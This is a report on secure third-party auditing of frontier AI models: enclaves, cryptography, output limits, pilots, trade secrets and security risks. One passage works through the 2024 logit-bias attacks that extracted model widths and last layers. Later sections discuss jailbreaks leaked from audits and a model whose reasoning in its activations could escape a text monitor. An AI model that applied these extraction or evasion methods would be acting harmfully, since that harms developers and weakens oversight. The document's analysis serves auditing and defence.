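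Attestation lets outsiders check which program is running inside. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone changes a single character of the software. The chip then signs the list of hashes, and an auditor compares them with the ones it expects before sending any data. To know which source code a hash corresponds to, someone has to be able to rebuild the software from that code and get the same hash.

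Attestation doesn't show that the program is safe. The chip would also sign the fingerprint of a program that sends the weights to a competitor, so both sides have to read the code or rely on someone who has.

AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that the ordinary processor (CPU) that feeds work to the GPU needs the same protection, because it also handles the readable text and the weights.

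The auditor and developer still have to trust the chip makers. Trask and colleagues describe this as a bet that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer will not collude against the user. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also lists side-channel leaks, active attacks and manipulation of memory addresses as known hardware threats, so the guarantee is strong but not absolute. Running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips would make a false result easier to catch, but it would also make a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the chips would expose the data.

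### A fine-tuning audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lock model from the first section could teach lock-picking if it stopped refusing. The auditor wants to keep its 300 training examples and 200 test questions hidden from the developer, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. The steps below adapt the procedure Trask and colleagues describe for ordinary testing.

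1. The two sides agree on a program that fixes the training method, the number of training steps, the scoring and the form of the result. The auditor develops its part on a mock model that takes the same inputs as the real one.
2. One side starts the trusted execution environment, perhaps on a rented cloud machine. It can switch the environment off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both sides check the attestation against the program they approved. If the fingerprints don't match, neither sends anything.
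4. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads the encrypted training data and tests. Only the environment can decrypt them.
5. The program tests the model, fine-tunes it on the 300 examples and tests it again.
6. The agreed result leaves. It might be two numbers, such as 4 competent answers out of 200 before fine-tuning and 130 after.
7. The environment shuts down and the chip destroys its key. Anything left of the fine-tuned version is then unreadable.

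This is better than a promise to delete the fine-tuned version, because both sides have read the program and know it contains no instruction to save a copy elsewhere. But if the auditor's examples are secret, the developer has less control in another respect, because it doesn't know what it is helping the auditor train the model to do.

Auditors using such a system also need something to compare the weights with to know that they are testing the correct ones. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, claim that auditors do know the weights are correct, but a developer could load a weaker model, and the attestation would correctly record that model's fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the audited model's fingerprint in a public log and serving customers from a trusted execution environment too, so that each reply comes with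 evidence that it came from the same model. This would work, but the developer would have to change how it runs its whole service. An easier option would be for the developer to show its regulator that the fingerprint in the log matches the released model, although everyone else would then have to trust the regulator.

### Encrypted computation and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust chip makers. In secret sharing, the owner of a number splits it into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The toy model's weight of 2.5 could become 7.1 on one server and −4.6 on another. To multiply the weight by the activation of 2.0, each server multiplies its own share by 2.0, which gives 14.2 on the first and −9.2 on the second. The results add up to 5.0, the correct logit. Neither server has access to the weight as long as they don't exchange shares.

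The activation in this example was public. If it is also secret, because it comes from the auditor's confidential question, the servers have to exchange messages to multiply the two secret numbers. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights does about a trillion multiplications per token, so this communication adds up quickly.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The auditor sends an encrypted question to the developer, who runs the model on it without being able to read it. The answer is also encrypted, and only the auditor has the key. The developer keeps the weights, but encryption alone does not prove that the developer ran the right model. Schnabl and colleagues cite a method that applies encryption to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Encrypted fine-tuning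 is still a research technique and is not yet practical for auditing a frontier model.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check that a developer ran the computation it claims to have run, without learning the model's weights. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. When an auditor sends a question, the developer returns the model's answer with a proof that weights with that fingerprint produced it. In principle, a developer could also prove that it had fine-tuned the model on agreed examples for an agreed number of steps. The proof would not show whether those examples were good or whether the auditor had asked the right question.

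Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which was itself slow. Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools in general will probably have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. For the next few years, trusted execution environments look like the more realistic way to hide both the model and the tests when auditing a very large model.

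### What an output limit protects

All these tools let some information out, because an audit that returned nothing would be pointless. An obvious precaution is to limit how much. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining trusted execution environments with a standard interface for reading a model's internal signals and a controlled exit that "bounds extraction risk".

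A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. If each job can return at most one megabyte, a thief who used every byte of every result would need a million jobs to copy the model. At 100 jobs a day, that would take about 27 years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model, and someone might have questioned the number of jobs.

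An output limit protects weights far better than it protects design secrets, which are much smaller. A 200-character sentence takes up about 200 bytes, so a one-megabyte result could hold 5,000 of them. Cutting the limit to one kilobyte would raise the number of jobs needed to copy the weights to a billion, but each result could still hold five sentences. Even a single yes or no can reveal some secrets, such as whether the model uses a particular technique.

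The limit also hinders honest auditors. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations per token at two bytes each. The activations for a single token take up two megabytes, twice the limit. An auditor who wants to study a conversation of several thousand tokens has to do the analysis inside the system and take away only a conclusion, such as how often a classifier found signs that the model recognised a test. NDIF can already calculate a measure on the server and return only the result. This works less well for exploratory research, where auditors need to look through the raw activations because they don't yet know what to measure.

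Developers can also make results less revealing without making them much shorter. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that "output privacy" techniques could stop someone from reverse-engineering a model from its outputs. Simple examples are rounding the results and adding a little random noise.

An auditor can learn some sensitive information without exporting any data. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive, and an auditor may be able to infer a rough upper limit on that size from the hardware the audit needs.

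### What developers and auditors have piloted

Published tests of these tools have progressed from a toy demonstration to a trial on a confidential commercial model in about two years. The tests covered very different things, so their costs are not directly comparable.

| Test | Model | Work done | Hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF (2024) | Up to Llama 3.1 405B, public weights | Reading and changing activations | Ordinary servers | A roughly constant communication delay, measured on models of up to 66 billion parameters |
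| OpenMined, UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic (2024) | GPT-2, public weights | A biology test with five rows of data | Trusted execution environment with an H100 GPU | 28 minutes in all, of which 71 seconds was transfer and computation |
| Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed, public weights | Three benchmarks of 500 prompts each | Trusted execution environment on a CPU | About 48 times the price per token of an ordinary GPU |
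| Pour Demain (2026) | GLM-5.1 with about 744 billion parameters, public weights | Reading activations | Trusted execution environment with eight H200 GPUs | 33.4% overhead |
| Google DeepMind and partners (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, closed | Confidential test prompts | Trusted execution environment with one H100 GPU | No measurement published; NVIDIA's figure is under 5% |

In the 2024 pilot described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's confidential models, and a public dataset in place of the institute's secret one. The participants spent most of the 28 minutes agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The researchers could also see the model's full architecture, which would not be acceptable for a real frontier model.

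Schnabl and colleagues ran their model on a CPU so that their design would work on widely available hardware. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU, since the trusted execution environment only about doubled the cost of running the model on one. The researchers expected a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but noted that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together on one model, which would have ruled out the largest models.

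By June 2026, this was no longer true. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had looked at how to make deeper audits secure. Tlaie then tested the idea at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, by reading the activations of GLM-5.1 in an environment that spanned eight GPUs. This account comes from McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company, Tinfoil, supplied the environment and sells such services, but they give enough detail to show how the time was spent.

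In ordinary use, GLM-5.1 ran 6.7% slower inside a trusted execution environment than outside it, and the gap was 33.4% when both runs included activation reading. Normally, the software records the long list of instructions for producing a token, and the GPU replays it. To read activations, the auditor has to turn the recording off, so the CPU sends each instruction separately, and inside the environment each one crosses an encrypted link.

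These percentages leave out the slowdown from activation reading. In a breakdown for another model, an ordinary run outside the environment took 0.445 seconds. Activation reading made it about 3.5 times as long, at 1.567 seconds, and the trusted execution environment's encryption added another 38%, bringing it to 2.168 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of the lost speed by keeping the recording for the layers that the auditor isn't reading. Even without that improvement, these delays wouldn't stop a serious audit.

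Google DeepMind's pilot, announced on 27 August 2026, was the first to use a confidential commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem it addressed to a student who sees the exam questions in advance. AVERI tested the model on unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used prompts of its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. (PySyft is OpenMined's software for submitting and approving the code.)

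As far as the system's builders knew, two groups had never before trusted such a system with real secrets. But the auditors only sent prompts and read the answers. They could have done this through Google's normal interface, which also hides the weights. The trusted execution environment added secrecy for the prompts, which is useful to auditors but doesn't give them deep access.

Trask and colleagues report that the secrecy also had gaps. OpenMined's system lets a developer hide parts of its code from the auditor, and checks that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. Google's code relied on proprietary operations that weren't on any such list, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. The auditor therefore couldn't inspect some of the code that went into the environment. Google also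 owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the attestation. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that some of the code couldn't be inspected. The pilot reduced how much the auditors had to trust Google, but they still had to trust it quite a lot.

The pilot used a fairly small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were in that memory at one byte each, the model has fewer than 80 billion parameters. At the same size per weight, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name clusters of protected machines as their next step.

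Hardware may also be an obstacle. NVIDIA reports that confidential computing adds minimal overhead to ordinary inference on its newer Blackwell chips, but some developers also use other companies' chips. Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. This claim comes from one person's newsletter, but it would help explain why Google ran the pilot on an NVIDIA chip. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* considers connecting a protected CPU to an AI chip instead of building the protection into the chip itself.

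None of these pilots ran fine-tuning on a frontier-scale closed model. Google's pilot used a closed model but gave no access to its internals, while Pour Demain read the internals of a model that anyone could download. Schnabl and colleagues said their design could accommodate fine-tuning but didn't try it. OpenAI's commercial service did fine-tune GPT-4o in place, but customers had to send OpenAI their training examples, which many auditors want to avoid.

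Fine-tuning in a trusted execution environment would probably be harder than the tests so far. Full fine-tuning stores a gradient and usually other values for each weight, so it needs several times as much memory as running the model. That requires more GPUs, which must exchange data throughout training, and the GLM-5.1 test suggests that encryption adds the most overhead to this communication. Low-rank adaptation would need much less memory. A sensible next pilot would use it on a mid-sized closed model and keep the auditor's training examples secret. This wouldn't require a cluster large enough for the best models.

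Beers and Toner concluded in 2025 that model owners could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. This was premature when the evidence for AI models was a rehearsal with GPT-2. The conclusion is now more convincing for tests that only involve sending prompts, and at least plausible for reading activations. For fine-tuning, a developer can still fairly reply that nobody has shown these tools working at the necessary scale, though the developer could help by offering a model for the test. Beers and Toner also noted that OpenMined's systems had so far let the model's owner approve or refuse every question. They wanted legislation to require companies to accept important research they would otherwise decline, because a developer can refuse a question it dislikes however well the system protects the weights.

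## Trade secrets and model architecture

Developers often cite trade secrets when they limit what auditors can see. Anthropic kept its architecture from METR, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI withhold material to protect its intellectual property. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a "tug-of-war" in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. OpenAI had already left GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

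A trade secret here can be a model's weights, its design, or the developer's know-how. The weights are the product of an expensive training run. The design includes how many layers the model has and how wide they are. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the design also includes the number of experts. Know-how is what the developer has learned about making models, including which data to use, what to reward in training, and what didn't work. A person could remember a useful piece of it without writing anything down.

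Different kinds of access expose different secrets.

| Access | Weights | Design | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | No copy, though a rival can imitate the behaviour | Little | Little |
| Reasoning traces | As above, but easier to imitate | Little | Some, since they show how the model works through problems |
| Token probabilities or logits | An equivalent of the last layer | Width | Little |
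| Fine-tuning in place | None directly | Little | Perhaps the developer's fine-tuning method |
| Activations and gradients | Perhaps parts, from many readings | Width, number of layers, perhaps experts | Little |
| Training code, data and rewards | None | Most of it | Most of it |
| Conversations with staff | None | Whatever they mention | Whatever they mention, including failures |

Apollo's access to OpenAI's training code, data and rewards could expose most of the model's design and the know-how behind it. Access to fine-tuning and activations, which the agreement's published terms don't mention, would expose much less. OpenAI can still withhold particular items, so nobody outside knows how much of the know-how Apollo sees. Even so, trade secrecy is a poor explanation for why the agreement leaves out fine-tuning but includes training records.

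### How logits give away a model's width

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers called the hidden vector by a fixed matrix of weights with one row per token. The result is the logits, one for each token. The hidden vector's length, usually written d, is the model's width. Wider models tend to have more weights in total, so the width is a clue to the model's size.

The table shows the logits for four prompts from a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two. An outsider can see the logits but not the weights or the hidden vectors.

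| Token | Weights (secret) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| E | 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Hidden vector (secret) | | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 | 5, 0 |

For prompt 1, the logit of token C is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. The outsider doesn't know this sum but can notice that the third column is the first plus the second, and the fourth is twice the second minus the first. The column for any further prompt would also be a blend of the first two, because the hidden vector has only two numbers that can vary. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a blend of the others. It can't exceed d, and here it is 2.

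Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is a perfect blend. The outsider therefore calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction. For these four columns they are 21.0, 6.8, 0 and 0. Rounding might turn the zeros into something like 0.01, so the outsider would count the values before the steepest drop. The outsider needs more prompts than the model's width, because two columns can't have a rank above 2 however wide the model is. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) tested this method on an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of sizeable singular values rose with each prompt until it reached 2,048, then stopped rising.

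The same calculation recovers a version of the matrix W, although not the exact weights. Doubling the first weight in every row and halving the first number in every hidden vector, for example, would leave all the logits the same. The outsider therefore can't tell which version is the original, but any of them would work equally well.

### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Commercial interfaces didn't return full lists of logits, but OpenAI's gave outsiders enough information to work out the logits relative to one another. It returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. Suppose the toy model's interface shows only the top two tokens, which for prompt 1 are E and C. The outsider adds 10 to the logit of D, and the interface now shows D and E, with D's log probability 5 higher than E's. Without the added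 10, D's logit is 5 lower than E's. Repeating this for every token gives the whole column relative to E, which is all the method needs.

Two groups published versions of this attack in March 2024. One group, Carlini and colleagues, came mostly from Google DeepMind and universities but included an OpenAI researcher, and it had OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models. Finding the width of ada (1,024) cost about $1, and recovering its last layer cost $4. For babbage, which was twice as wide, the same steps cost $2 and $12. Finding the widths of two GPT-3.5 models cost $200 and $800. The group estimated that recovering those models' last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but chose not to extract them so that the weights would stay secure.

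OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. It did not object to their publishing the widths of models it had retired. This is fairly direct evidence that the company considered even a single number about a current model's design worth protecting, and that it expected such a secret to become less valuable over time.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of GPT-3.5 without confirmation from OpenAI. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities for under $1,000 and found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted outputs could only raise the count. The guess was reasonable but uncertain, since babbage-002, another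 model that Carlini's group attacked, had a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two. Finlayson and colleagues also noted that width alone doesn't determine a model's size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 had about 7 billion weights, but a mixture of experts could have many more. The attacks thus revealed the width but not the number of layers or experts.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. An obvious defence was to stop customers from using logit bias and seeing log probabilities in the same query, because that combination made the attack about ten times cheaper. Blocking it makes the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues also had a version that used no log probabilities, though it needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Removing logit bias would have stopped every method known at the time, but customers used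 it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words.

Finlayson and colleagues thought developers should leave the leak open. The set of logits a model can produce is a signature that outsiders can use to detect a change of model. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the developer has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new signature suggests more thorough retraining. This would help auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers get. Finlayson and colleagues also argued that knowing the width of another company's model couldn't help a competitor improve its own. That seems right for width, but less obviously so for a new kind of layer.

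In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, but *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how the same outputs may also reveal a narrow layer just beneath it, if the model has one. An auditor with deep access wouldn't need these methods. At AL2, the auditor receives token probabilities by agreement. At AL3, the auditor can find the width by counting the activations returned for one token, and the depth by counting the layers that return them.

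### Distillation and reasoning traces

A rival can also copy what a model does without learning anything about its design. In distillation, the rival sends a strong model many tasks, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this legitimate when developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model.

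American developers complained about distillation in 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI told a House committee that its Chinese rival DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to disguise this, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Google published an account of distillation the same day, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By April the White House had taken up the complaint. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the presidential science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in a memo that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seem comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost.

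These accusations come from companies that want less competition, and outsiders can't easily check them. Fortune (2025) pointed out, when the dispute with DeepSeek began, that OpenAI would struggle to prove its case without seeing DeepSeek's internal data. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's complaint in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and normal industry practice. Still, the developers evidently believe that distillation harms them, and that belief matters more than whether the accusations are true for explaining how they treat auditors.

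Developers guard reasoning traces in particular because rivals can use them for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If a model shows forty lines of working for a hard maths problem, a rival's model can learn the method, whereas the answer alone gives it only one number to imitate. OpenAI hid the raw traces of o1, its first reasoning model, from users in 2024. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* says that DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, just over 150,000 of them, were aimed at reasoning. Logits are also useful for distillation because they show how likely the model was to choose each alternative.

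An auditor who ran 10,000 tests, though, would collect less than 0.1% as many exchanges as Anthropic complained about, and would do so under its own name and a contract. Raw traces from an unreleased model are probably worth more per example than anything a customer can buy, so a developer has good reason to track and limit how many are copied off its machines. But this doesn't justify refusing to let an auditor read traces on those machines, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows Apollo to see traces from training.

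### What auditors carry in their heads

Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who review several companies could pass on tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people pick up at work and use without thinking about where it came from. For example, an auditor might learn at one developer that a certain mixture of training data fixed a problem with coding. If an engineer at the next developer complains of the same problem, the auditor might suggest looking at the data. The auditor would then have broken a promise of confidentiality without copying any files, and perhaps without realising it.

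*Frontier AI Auditing* mentions information spillovers as a concern when several companies share an auditor. The concern is realistic, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the paper also lists the spread of good practices and effective safeguards between companies as an advantage of sharing an auditor, and this benefit is hard to separate from the risk. A reward scheme that stops a model from cheating on coding tests is a safeguard, but it probably also makes a better coding product, so a developer that invented one may not want its auditor to share it with other companies.

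Escorts and document logs discourage auditors from copying trade secrets, but auditors can still remember what they see, and an escort may keep staff from speaking frankly. Limiting what each auditor learns seems more useful, for example by having one study training while another studies security.

A stricter option is exclusivity, which requires an auditor to work for only one developer. This closes the most direct route for secrets to reach a rival but creates a worse problem, because an auditor with one client can't afford to lose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit firms avoid depending heavily on any one client, and notes that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An exclusive auditor with no other work would get 100% of its fees from one client. Making individual staff exclusive, rather than the whole firm, avoids most of this dependence.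 The six METR employees at Anthropic already work behind a barrier that stops what they learn from reaching their METR colleagues. But a small organisation has enough specialists to do this for only a few developers, and it can no longer have the same person compare two of them.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an auditor and a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such periods in both directions, mainly to protect independence, since an auditor who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. A wait before joining a rival would also protect secrets, because details of a design lose value as newer models replace it. But few people have the skills to do audits, so long waits could leave too few auditors. The paper suggests that recent employees of a developer could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. This would limit bias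 more than it would protect secrets, since the task itself may involve them.

Auditors' financial interests need similar care. The same proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. A developer worried about its secrets would care at least as much about auditors owning shares in its competitors.

None of these remedies fully protects a developer's trade secrets, but neither do its safeguards against engineers leaving for a rival. A developer needs engineers to build a model, whereas it can avoid the extra risk from auditors by not admitting them. Its concern about auditors is therefore understandable, though that doesn't make it a large one.

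### How far the comparison with other industries holds

The usual reply to the fear of leaks is that companies in other industries already share secrets with outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites financial auditors, product-testing laboratories, potential buyers, and penetration testers (people hired to break into computer systems and report how they did it). These outsiders work under confidentiality agreements and may be liable for leaks. The paper proposes professional sanctions for AI auditors who mishandle information.

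The comparison with accountants is weaker than it sounds. AI developers are afraid that a competitor will learn how to make their product. A company's accounts wouldn't teach a competitor that, though they could help it set its prices. Accountants also belong to an established profession with a great deal to lose. AI auditing has no accreditation body that could end the career of someone who leaked secrets, and the paper recommends creating one. For now, an AI auditor's good behaviour depends mostly on contracts and on wanting to be invited back.

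Accountants' clients don't always have a choice. Much of the audit industry grew up around legal requirements, and the paper acknowledges that product testing, too, has often needed regulation to get every company to participate. Companies accept the risk of letting auditors in when the alternative is breaking the law or losing customers, but this doesn't show that they would accept it without that pressure.

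Penetration testers are a better comparison for auditors. They often see technical secrets that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and companies hire them anyway to find security flaws. Merger negotiations may be the best comparison, because the outsider can be a direct competitor. Before a sale, the two companies can set up a "clean team", a group that sees the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. A developer could ask the same of an auditor's staff. The arrangement suits a negotiation of a few months better than an audit that goes on for years, but it shows that even competitors can share secrets when both want the result.

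The best-known audit failures in other industries had little to do with leaks. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the case to show how a valued client can weaken an auditor's judgement. Arthur Andersen was too close to Enron, and rules that protect secrets by tying an AI auditor more closely to one developer could recreate that problem.

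Export controls are one difference that favours the developers. They may stop some foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information, as the paper notes, so an auditor with staff from several countries might be unable to share everything within its team. That is a reason to choose carefully who does the work, though, and a developer with an international staff has to solve the same problem.

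### What remains secret when nothing can be copied

If an audit runs on a system that releases only an agreed result, the weights are safe from copying, apart from slow leakage that an output limit can control. Distillation also stops being a serious worry, because the model's answers and traces stay inside the system.

The design is harder to hide, but a developer can limit what the auditor learns about it. If the system returns only a classifier's verdict on the activations, the auditor can't count them to find the model's width. The developer could also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding dimensions filled with noise. They also cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server could work out the size of every hidden layer, so the developer would need to secure the server too.

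A developer may not have to open the whole model. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them increasing access, first to a model's outputs, then to its probabilities or raw scores, then to one hidden layer after another. When the task was to spot lies told by four open language models, access to one hidden layer made the crucial difference, and further layers mattered much less. In an audit for unequal treatment of two groups, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than greater access did. Deep access was decisive in the third task, which was to detect a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The first task used models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the other two used small classifiers, so the pattern may not carry over to frontier models. Still, the results suggest that auditors should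 specify which layers a test needs, and that they often need less than "access to the architecture".

Know-how is the main difficulty, because an auditor sometimes has to understand a secret to judge the risk. For example, Apollo is checking several claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting human control, and someone has to read the reward rules to check that one. A program could search the rules for suspicious words, but a rule that rewards the model for finishing a task quickly might also teach it to avoid being interrupted, and only a person who understands the rule would see that. That person will still know the rule after the audit, whatever processor was used to protect it.

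An architectural detail can be both a trade secret and something an auditor needs to know. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in text. Competitors would want to know how it works. An auditor would need to know at least that it exists, because a monitor that reads the model's text could miss a plan the model never wrote down. Anthropic's promise to METR about sharing architectural details in high-stakes cases could apply here, but Anthropic decides which cases those are, and METR may not know enough about the design to realise it should ask.

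Apollo's idea of an outside reviewer who reports only a verdict might help, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Either way, the auditor has to trust a summary of the most important evidence, and the AI summariser might well be the developer's own model. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the paper proposes that auditors count the refusal against the company in their conclusions, as financial auditors do, so the developer would not get a clean report.

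## Theft, leaks and models that act outside the test

Security is a stronger reason for refusing access than commercial secrecy. If a competitor learns how a developer built its model, the developer loses money, but a criminal who gets hold of the model itself may also harm people who have never dealt with the developer.

During an audit, the model's weights could get out, and so could knowledge of where its safeguards fail. The model could also act outside the test if an environment that should be sealed off turns out to have an internet connection. These risks need different precautions, and deep access doesn't make all of them worse.

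### Stolen weights

A developer can close a customer's account, but it can't take back stolen weights or make a thief use its filters. An auditor who receives the weights becomes another target for thieves, and perhaps an easier one. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 5% chance of stealing them from each auditor with a copy. If there are three auditors and the thefts are unrelated, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95³, or about 15%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the auditors' copies.

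The usual standard for judging a developer's defences is the set of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 skilled hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 should stop their top-priority operations.

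Developers' public claims are hard to place on this scale. OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, internal and external penetration testing, and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, in an update on its safety commitments. These measures are sensible, but companies at SL2 and SL4 could both have them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had implemented its ASL-3 security standard. That standard aimed to stop criminals and most other private attackers but did not cover states that target the company specifically, so it falls short of SL4. A small non-profit auditor would struggle to meet even the ASL-3 standard, so a developer has good reason not to send it the weights.

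At least one such leak has happened. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection. But Meta had let the researchers download the model, so the leak shows the risk of handing over weights. It isn't evidence about auditors who work on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

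Hurel and colleagues worked with their workshop participants to rate each kind of access as a high, medium or low contributor to each kind of harm. They rated the ability to read a model's internals as a high contributor to theft, but their category of "internals" includes the weights as well as activations and architecture. The rating makes sense for an auditor who can download the weights. It looks too high for one who can only request activations through an interface that limits how much it returns.

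An auditor's own security matters even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, because a thief could steal the auditor's login and do whatever the auditor could do. Hurel and colleagues give an example from August 2025, when attackers stole the digital tokens that connected an AI chatbot to companies' Salesforce accounts and used them to take large amounts of customer data. They found that stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after the work has finished, increase the risk of every kind of access. They gave the ability to alter a model the highest overall risk rating, and a stolen login would be very serious if it let the thief alter a model that customers use. But an auditor needs only a separate copy on the developer's servers, and tampering with that copy wouldn't affect anyone else.

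### Leaked weaknesses

Charnock and colleagues describe a less obvious risk of letting auditors fine-tune a model or examine its safety filters. The auditor learns which harmful abilities the model has, how to get around its safeguards, and what the filters miss. A dishonest auditor could use this information, and so could criminals if the auditor stored it carelessly.

How much a leak would help a criminal depends on what kind of weakness it reveals. If an auditor finds a wording of the lock question that the filter doesn't catch, and it leaks, anyone with an account could use it the same day. If the auditor instead finds 300 training examples that stop the model from refusing, they are useful only to someone who can fine-tune the model, either because the developer sells fine-tuning or because the weights have leaked. As far as leaks are concerned, a developer therefore has more to fear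 from giving auditors access to its filters than from letting them fine-tune. White-box access falls in between, because an auditor can use gradients to search for a prompt that defeats the model's training, and that prompt may then work for customers who don't have white-box access.

Auditors with only black-box access also discover weaknesses. Hurel and colleagues rated the contribution of ordinary querying to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) as high, and that of reading internals as only medium. These ratings are rough expert judgements, but they are consistent with most known jailbreaks coming from people typing into a chat window. Charnock and colleagues worry that a malicious evaluator might use a "helpful-only" model, one without harmlessness training, to carry out a cyberattack. Their scale places such a model at AL1, the lowest level of access, so refusing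 to allow fine-tuning or the reading of activations would not prevent this.

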